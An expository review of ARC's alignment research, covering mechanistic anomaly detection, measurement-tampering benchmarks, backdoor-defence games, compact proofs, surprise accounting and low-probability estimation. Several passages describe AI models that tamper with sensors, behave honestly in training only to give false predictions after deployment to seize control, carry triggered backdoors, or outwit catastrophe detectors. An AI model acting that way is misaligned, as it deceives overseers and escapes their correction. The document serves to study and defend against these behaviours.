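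A prime and a Carmichael number pass the Fermat test because they meet the same condition, that n − 1 is divisible by p − 1 for every prime factor p of n. A prime meets it trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. For 561 it holds by coincidence, since 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Someone who used only the Fermat test to search for a prime with some rare extra property might find a Carmichael number instead. In the same way, a search for actions that lead to good-looking video might find tampering, and the predictor might contain nothing that distinguishes tampering from success.

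Better tests for primes exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which repeatedly halves the exponent. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 therefore leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave that remainder, so 561 must be composite. However, mathematicians did not have such tests until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. Training might likewise produce a network that uses two mechanisms without producing a way to tell them apart.

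ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient algorithm could separate. Even so, the post gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, other methods would face the problem too. In ARC's terms, the network would not "know" that it was predicting tampering. Perfect labels for every situation would not help, because there would be no efficient rule for gradient descent to learn from them. ARC's fallback was to exploit some further property of tampering, for example by making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. ARC disliked relying on this because the most capable systems might still favour tampering and be held back only by physical obstacles.

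### Harmless novelty

A method that could separate every pair of mechanisms might flag too much. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, and the AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so ARC expects that the method might flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. The same problem arises in the game of life with a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders. A glider from a gun crosses A and B in the normal way, but the explanation assumed that gliders come from the random starting grid.

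This could be a common problem. Vaniver, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, argued that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, listed the relation between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems.

ARC had three replies. First, an AI system limited to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman things, including carrying out plans that nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. Second, in some applications, people could examine every unfamiliar case before allowing it. Third, and most important in ARC's view, using two sensors might avoid the false alarms altogether.

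Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If nobody tries to steal it, or if a clever defence stops the robber, the diamond being safe causes both the normal picture and the normal plate reading. A robber who takes it must falsify the two separately. ARC's idea is to look for the latest common cause of both readings. On a new input, the method looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement. After a clever defence, it should find none, because any account of the two readings goes through the diamond being safe, and the explanation already needs the fact that a safe diamond makes the readings agree in order to explain the trusted data. After tampering, it should find one, because the trusted data can be explained without the robber's role in making the false readings agree, so the method can leave that link out.

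ARC was not sure that this would work, or even what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, and it mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The proposal also leaves open how detailed the usual reason should be. For example, if a lock withstands a new kind of drill, it has worked for the usual reason if the explanation mentions only the lock, but it may have worked for a new reason if the explanation describes how the lock resists drilling. A broad explanation reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for bad behaviour to count as normal.

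That trade-off also matters when the method is applied to a model that behaves well in training only because it plans to misbehave later. ARC imagines a video predictor whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. In training, it predicts accurately because it expects to be replaced otherwise. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help it gain control. On a broad description, its reason is the same in both cases, because it always gives the prediction it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

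ARC's answer is to explain why the model's outputs vary instead of why it produces outputs at all. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary because of its strategy, which explained none of the variation in training. This requires very clean training data. If the model had already given slightly false predictions in training whenever that helped it, its strategy would explain some of the variation, and the method might treat that strategy as normal. Detection could also come too late. Normally people could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, but ARC acknowledged that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

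### Tests that use activations in place of explanations

Researchers who wanted to test the idea on language models had no heuristic explanations of them, so they looked for unusual patterns in the models' activations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always right on a trusted part of the data, but on an untrusted part they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur.

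One of the datasets consists of short programs, with test results as the measurements. For example, the tests for a function that should add two numbers check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and that 2 + 2 gives 4, but a function that doubles its first input also passes both. In another dataset, programs act on a simulated vault, and the measurements are properties such as the hardness of the hardest object inside. The third contains stories by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, about an AI system that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors. In the last, the task is to infer whether a text meets a certain condition from changes that a language model made to it.

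Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones. They then tried to separate real successes from fake ones without using the true answers for the untrusted data. Most of their methods train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input:

- The tampering probe learns to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree with one another. The hope is that these cases contain failed tampering and that successful tampering will produce similar activations.
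- The "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted data. The hope is that fakes will look less like the trusted cases than real successes do.
- A third probe learns to predict success on trusted data after the researchers have removed the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive.

A further method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model but leaves some untrusted examples out of one part of the training.

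Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They used the same kind of score to measure how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Score for predicting measurements | Detection of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
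| Diamond in a vault | Codegen, 350 million weights | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3,825 | 0.91 | The three probes beat the baselines; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 5,313 | 0.75 | The tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Codegen, 2 billion | 113,560 | 0.80 | The baselines beat the new methods |

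For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true answers. On the stories it was almost perfect, and no other method came close. Some classifiers trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they systematically ranked fakes above real cases. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond dataset, writing in their summary of results that all four successful methods came close to the classifier trained on the true answers, and in their discussion that none did.

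Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering in these datasets themselves instead of training a model that learned to tamper. They thought the function dataset was the closest to a problem that engineers would soon face, but its inputs include the test cases, which is very unrealistic. The tampering probe relies on strong evidence left by failed attempts at tampering, but the function and text datasets contain no such evidence.

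Johnston and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a research organisation, tested a wider range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used language models trained on deliberately modified data. Their detectors flagged test cases on which a model's internal features differed substantially from those on a training set. They tried many kinds of features and many rules for scoring the differences. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective for every model and task. They concluded that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

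These failures are evidence against the substitutes more than against ARC's proposal. A detector that only compares activations cannot identify which differences affected the output, and an explanation is supposed to provide that information. But the experiments provide no evidence that a detector based on explanations would do better.

### Backdoors as a game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Backdoors make a convenient test case because the two mechanisms are there by design. ARC proposed the task of recognising a triggered input when it arrives. It expected this to be much easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger, which cryptographers had shown can be infeasible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the task into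 a game about functions whose output is 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

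The defender can fully examine the function it receives but does not see the other one. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could make f and f\* interchangeable, and the defender could do no better than guess.

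If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Functions that equal 1 above some cut-off have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

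max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning strategy is to predict what the original function would have output. The defender draws a batch of random inputs, records the given function's outputs on them, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input. If the batch contains no input on which f and f\* differ, the prediction depends only on the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. For d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the proof uses batches of about 20,000 inputs, each with at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the functions differ. With enough batches, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games. But VC dimension generally grows with the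 number of weights, so for a large network this guarantee covers only changes that affect an extremely small fraction of inputs.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues showed that a class is defendable, for small enough ε, whenever an efficient algorithm can learn its functions from random examples. The defender uses the same strategy with the efficient algorithm. The converse is false, because they also constructed a somewhat contrived class from random functions that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently.

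Their main negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, which can perform any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the output on only a single input. The proof relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently work out how it operates. A simple test would recognise each backdoored circuit's trigger, so the two mechanisms are distinct, but no efficient algorithm can find that test by examining the circuit. The theorem applies to deliberately obfuscated circuits, so it leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a network with this problem.

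Decision trees show how a defender can use a function's structure instead of learning its behaviour. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf at depth k. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k\* in the modified one. The two paths together fix at most k + k\* bits, and the trees disagree on every input with those bit values, so 2^−(k + k\*) is at most ε. If ε is one in a trillion, k + k\* must be at least 40.

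The trigger must therefore reach a depth of at least 20 in one of the trees. For an original tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input gets that deep is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can flag any input that reaches depth 20 or more. False alarms and missed triggers each occur at most 0.1% of the time. This check takes a single run of the tree and no random samples, so it is much faster than learning the function. Christiano and colleagues did not find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but impossible to learn efficiently, though they suggested that circuits with only logarithmically many layers might be one.

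## 2024: Scoring explanations by proof length and by surprise

An explanation can be correct and still leave out most of what a network does, so researchers need a way to score how much it explains. Two methods appeared in June 2024. One turns the explanation into a proof about the network, then measures the proof's length and the strength of its conclusion. The other, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence remains after the explanation. ARC proposed surprise accounting and funded the work on proofs.

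### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

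The networks are small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. Each turns every input number into a list of 32 values. A component called an attention head then scores the four positions, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average information from the positions. The network adds information about the last number, computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

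Gross and colleagues examined the weights to work out how the networks find the largest number. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the input number, and the conversion to attention weights is exponential, so 50 receives about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. The head then copies what it attends to, so 50 gets the highest answer score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention score that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

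### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Each proof in the paper combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

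The longest proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't reduce the correct answer's lead by more than two copies of the worse number would. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call this proof "cubic" because the number of these combinations grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

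The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest receive little attention, so these proofs assume the worst possible third number instead of trying each one. But separate worst-case assumptions can contradict each other. For example, a proof might need the minimum of f + g, where both depend on the same number y. When y = 1, f is 10 and g averages 0; when y = 2, f is 0 and g averages 10. Another input moves g up or down by at most 1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, but this uses y = 2 for f and y = 1 for g. Adding g's average for each y to f first, then subtracting 1 for the remaining variation, gives 10 − 1 = 9, the true minimum. This averaging doubled the guaranteed accuracy of one sub-cubic proof.

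The 102 proof strategies are the brute-force proof, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants made by combining 10, 5 and 2 options for different parts of the calculation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
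| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic variant whose cost grows most slowly with network size | 2 million | 8,000 | 28.3% |

"Unexplained dimensions" are the values that a proof must find by checking because the explanation does not supply them. The brute-force proof needs all 64 answer scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion values. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding a network makes it possible to prove things about it with less computation.

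The quality of an explanation also affected the bound. Some proofs assume that an attention score depends only on the number receiving the attention. This is nearly true, since the pattern produced by that number is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table of scores. The same proof strategy gave a tighter bound in networks where this pattern was more dominant, but even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation between networks.

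Across all the strategies, though, proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this by comparing understanding to compression. Understanding lets a proof discard detail, and the bound gets worse unless that detail has no effect at all. A reader can therefore learn little about an explanation from a bound of 70% without also knowing the length of the proof.

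The advantage of shorter proofs grows with the number of inputs. The researchers trained 604 more networks, most of them to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### When small errors might all point the same way

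The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was what they call structureless noise, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern they could identify. Suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs have no pattern, the total will usually be around 1 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for a total of 100.

Multiplication makes this worse. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in each of the three multiplications, every entry is a sum of 32 products. For matrices of random signs, the worst case is √32 ≈ 5.7 times the typical result after one multiplication and about 180 times after three. When Gross and colleagues simplified each trained matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy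 guarantee became trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would give the actual error, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *40* (2025), Gross again named randomness as the biggest difficulty. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise, hoping to make it possible to prove things about them. Because this approach changes the network, it would not help explain one that someone else had already trained.

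### Follow-up proofs on groups and modular addition

The 2024 proofs did not reveal anything qualitatively new about the networks, but two follow-ups later that year did, partly because attempts at proof exposed gaps in existing explanations.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the two combined. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had claimed in 2023 that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead respond to particular sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move one given object to one given place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating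 Explanations*, used this disagreement to show why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They judged compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of the qualities that philosophers value in explanations, though Jaburi had also co-written the proofs in the 2024 paper with Wu.

Wu and colleagues found structure that neither account had included. The weights of related neurons come from a small set of vectors that the rearrangements permute among themselves. For one common type of neuron, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In an idealised network built exactly this way, the score of a candidate answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For the correct answer, this combination is always the rearrangement that moves nothing. One run of the idealised network is therefore enough to check whether it is right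 on all 14,400 pairs.

The proof then calculates the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how much the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the trained network must answer correctly.

This calculation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the 100 networks tested. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force. The guarantee was 0% for about half of the networks, and many of these departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

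A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have turned the earlier account into a proof using needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But the experiments supporting that account were also weak evidence. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of a network and measured the effects. When Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the account could not describe, the results were broadly similar.

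Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder on division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the input and output of its layer of 512 ReLU neurons but had not explained how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

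taken over φ from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, much as in a school approximation to an integral.

The slope of the curve is at most 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles are enough to bound the error for every input. In the main network, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the approximation. For example, one region may have too many rectangles and its neighbour too few, so that their errors partly cancel, but they knew no efficient way to calculate this. Their result bounds the error of one part of the network's calculation but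 does not guarantee the accuracy of its answers.

In 100 of the 151 networks trained, each neuron's main input and output frequencies matched, as the explanation requires. The integral's contribution shrinks almost to zero for certain differences between a and b, yet the networks still answer correctly because most neurons have a weaker second frequency, usually twice the first, which favours the correct answer in exactly those cases.

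### Proofs from automatically learned features

In all this work, people had to devise a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a separately trained model that reconstructs a network's activations at several layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof bounds, layer by layer, how far the reconstruction can drift from the real activations. The bound assumes that each layer magnifies the existing error as much as it could magnify any difference. If every layer could double the error, an initial error of 0.01 would give a bound above 10 after ten layers.

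Interactions between features cause new errors. If one feature contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 0, but treating the features separately and adding the results would give 1. In a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In a middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

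The method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of ReLU neurons, but its bound for the whole model was vacuous. Accumulating errors, which Gross and colleagues had identified as a problem two years earlier, still prevented useful proofs about even a small language model.

### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

The presumption of independence removes the need to assume the worst case. For the 10,000 errors of ±0.01, the estimated total is about 0, compared with a worst-case limit of 100. Gross and colleagues suggested relaxing worst-case proofs in this direction.

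Gabriel Wu tried this on the task of finding the largest number, while visiting ARC. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used a network that receives ten different numbers from a range of 64. The aim was to estimate its "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The estimator tracks the distribution of each intermediate quantity by dividing it into ten equally likely bins and storing the mean of each. It then proceeds as follows:

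1. Fix the largest number, and consider each possible last number in turn. Calculate the distribution of the attention score for the largest number and for a randomly chosen other number. Apart from the binning, this step is exact.
2. Convert the scores into attention weights, treating the scores at different positions as independent. Then average over the possible last numbers.
3. Estimate the distribution of each answer's score by adding four terms: the effect of attending to the largest number, the effect of attending to the others, the direct effect of the last number, and a constant. Treat these terms as independent.
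4. Convert the answer scores into probabilities and take the mean probability of the correct answer.

The method repeats this for each possible largest number and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that number is to be the largest. Computing this final estimate takes about three seconds.

For the trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the measured soft accuracy was 0.99990. This close match is a weak test of the estimator, since any method that predicted near-perfect performance would have come close. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.4% for networks that handle ten numbers, but this figure is only roughly comparable with the estimate because the proof concerns ordinary accuracy and allows repeated numbers.

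Wu therefore also made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight. On these, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Some of the independence assumptions are false. For instance, the attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the largest number means less for the others, but the third step ignores this. Wu did not trace the error to any particular assumption. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimates, so part of the error may come from the binning.

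A proven bound holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The program that Wu and colleagues used for groups, for example, accepts any proposed explanation, and a false one can only weaken the guarantee. A heuristic estimate has no such protection, as the 2.5-point error illustrates. Someone who needs to know that a network is at least 90% accurate can rely on a proof that it is at least 91% accurate, but not on a heuristic estimate of 99%.

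ARC nevertheless considers proofs unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It also wanted to score heuristic explanations, but proof length and tightness do not apply to them.

### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures how much coincidence is left in a network's behaviour once someone has explained it. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. ARC defines

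total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts that it points out but does not account for, each of which could have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew those facts. The two parts resemble proof length and tightness of the bound, but both are measured in bits, so adding them gives a single number for comparing explanations.

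ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The same eight inputs go into the top and bottom halves of the circuit. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates at various points, and a final OR gate combines the two halves' outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

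With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output drops to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total, including the added bit, falls to about 107.25 bits.

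The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight places where inputs enter the trees, exactly one half has a NOT gate. At each of the seven later places, either both halves have one or neither does. Including this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, one for each matching pair of places. The pattern makes corresponding values in the two halves tend to be opposites. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs, but it halves at each of the three layers of gates, because the explanation so far treats the AND and OR gates as random. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%. The resulting drop in surprise barely offsets the 15 bits added to the explanation, so the total falls by less than a tenth of a bit.

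The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be true. The final OR gate therefore always outputs TRUE, which leaves no surprise in the outputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits given the explanation | Total |
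|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23 remaining bits come from how ARC built the circuit. ARC chose the top half at random, then built the bottom half as its opposite and joined them with an OR gate. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, one for each of 7 gates, 15 places for NOT gates and the final gate. A random search would have needed about 2²³ ≈ 8.4 million attempts on average to find the same matches. ARC calls these 23 bits the amount of optimization behind the behaviour. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than that amount, because the process that selected the circuit then accounts for all the coincidence and there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

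Training selects a neural network's parameters. Wu put the allowance for the number-finding network at roughly its number of parameters, about 8,500, or less if its behaviour does not depend on their exact values. Wu did not add up the surprise in the heuristic estimator but strongly suspected that it exceeded this allowance. An accurate estimate can therefore come from an incomplete explanation. Researchers applied the same test to small recurrent networks in 2026.

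If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, ARC's criterion allows a table of those facts as the explanation, unless a description of how the network generalises has a lower total.

ARC knew from the start that the circuit's output was always TRUE, but nobody can check every input to a large network. In a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, ARC suggested using random samples to establish a weaker claim, such as that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs. Researchers would then find the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise and use it to estimate how likely the misbehaviour is. For example, the 23-bit explanation of the circuit is probably also the best explanation of the claim that at least 99% of outputs are TRUE, and it shows that all of them are.

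ARC hoped to find such explanations automatically by starting with a general-purpose explanation that has adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to reduce the total surprise. It expected to do this while the network was training, because an explanation has to account for how training shaped the weights, including any backdoor. ARC had no working algorithm for this in June 2024. It was already considering objectives other than surprise for events too rare to appear in samples.

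## 2024–2025: Rare outputs and the attempt to beat random sampling

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a kind of output that is too rare to appear in any feasible number of test runs. ARC published its first experiments on the problem in 2024. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that equals 1 for outputs of that kind and 0 for all others, the goal is to estimate the mean of C(M(x)) for inputs x drawn from D.

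Suppose a developer runs a model on a million random inputs and never sees the output. If the output has probability p on each input, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That is 99.99% when p is one in ten billion, and even closer to 100% when p is one in 10²⁰. The result therefore gives almost no reason to favour either figure, although one is ten billion times the other. It shows only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about three in a million.

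That limit may not be low enough, because a model in wide use handles far more inputs than its developer can test. An output with a probability of one in a billion will occur about ten times in ten billion runs. Wu and Hilton also point out that the inputs can change, so an output that almost never occurs on the test distribution can become common once users try to provoke it. They might do this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

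In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers don't know, such as the president's name. If three such details must be right, and a random choice gets each one right one time in a thousand, one document in a billion will convince the model. Sampling would almost certainly miss such a document. A method that examines the model's internals might instead find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. The developer could then reject or retrain the model without seeing a convincing document.

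The estimate could also guide training. ARC describes a scheme that uses a catastrophe detector, a classifier that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector might consist of several copies of a language model that together investigate whether an output is suspicious. The developer adjusts the input distribution to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while adjusting the model to make them as unlikely as possible. Both adjustments need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and estimating it by sampling gets slower as training makes catastrophes rarer. Checking every output after release may also be impractical, because the detector could take much longer to run than the model.

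Better estimates would not stop a model smarter than the detector from fooling it. ARC hopes to use mechanistic anomaly detection to train the model to get a 0 from the detector for the usual reason. But it has no working method for this, and since 2025 it has concentrated on estimation.

### Four methods for finding or extrapolating to a rare token

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Other researchers had trained these models on web text and Python code to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from a vocabulary of 48,262. Each model gives every token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event was the model outputting a particular target token.

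The inputs came from eight distributions. One produces hexadecimal characters, another Spanish word fragments, and another Python tokens that always end in a colon. Each distribution draws the token at every position independently, so the inputs resemble a certain kind of text but make no sense. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For hexadecimal characters, only 159 tokens qualified on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used all of those. The measured probabilities are rough near one in a billion, where a token appeared only about four times.

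Each method could use roughly 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, random sampling has about a one-in-15,000 chance of finding even one instance of a token with a one-in-a-billion probability.

Two of the methods rely on importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when a certain word fills three positions, and the word has a probability of 1/1,000 at each. The true probability is one in a billion. If we raise the word's probability to 1/2 at each position, one input in eight produces the target. Such an input is (1/500)³ times as likely under the original distribution, so we weight each success by that ratio. The estimate then averages 1/8 × (1/500)³, which equals the true probability. A few hundred runs are enough, provided we know which word to favour.

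Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds such words with gradients, which measure how the target's logit responds to small changes in the input. It gives each token a new probability proportional to

p · e^(s/T),

where p is the original probability, s is the token's average effect on the target's logit, and T controls how far the new distribution departs from the old one. The method updates these probabilities over 256 batches of 256 inputs. It still draws each position independently, so it may miss a target that depends on a combination, for example on the last two tokens being the same.

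Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can account for combinations of tokens because it takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it uses a gradient to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs with a high target logit more often. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

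The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and treats this gap as Gaussian.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the activations just before the model computes its logits into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along the direction in which the least unusual change would make the model output the target, and part b is everything else. QLD then applies the presumption of independence, treating the parts as independent and combining every a with every b. This turns 65,536 real sets of activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and sorting lets QLD count how many would produce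 the target without checking each one. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes only about 32,000 real samples if the target depends equally on both parts, but recombining them gains nothing if it depends on just one.

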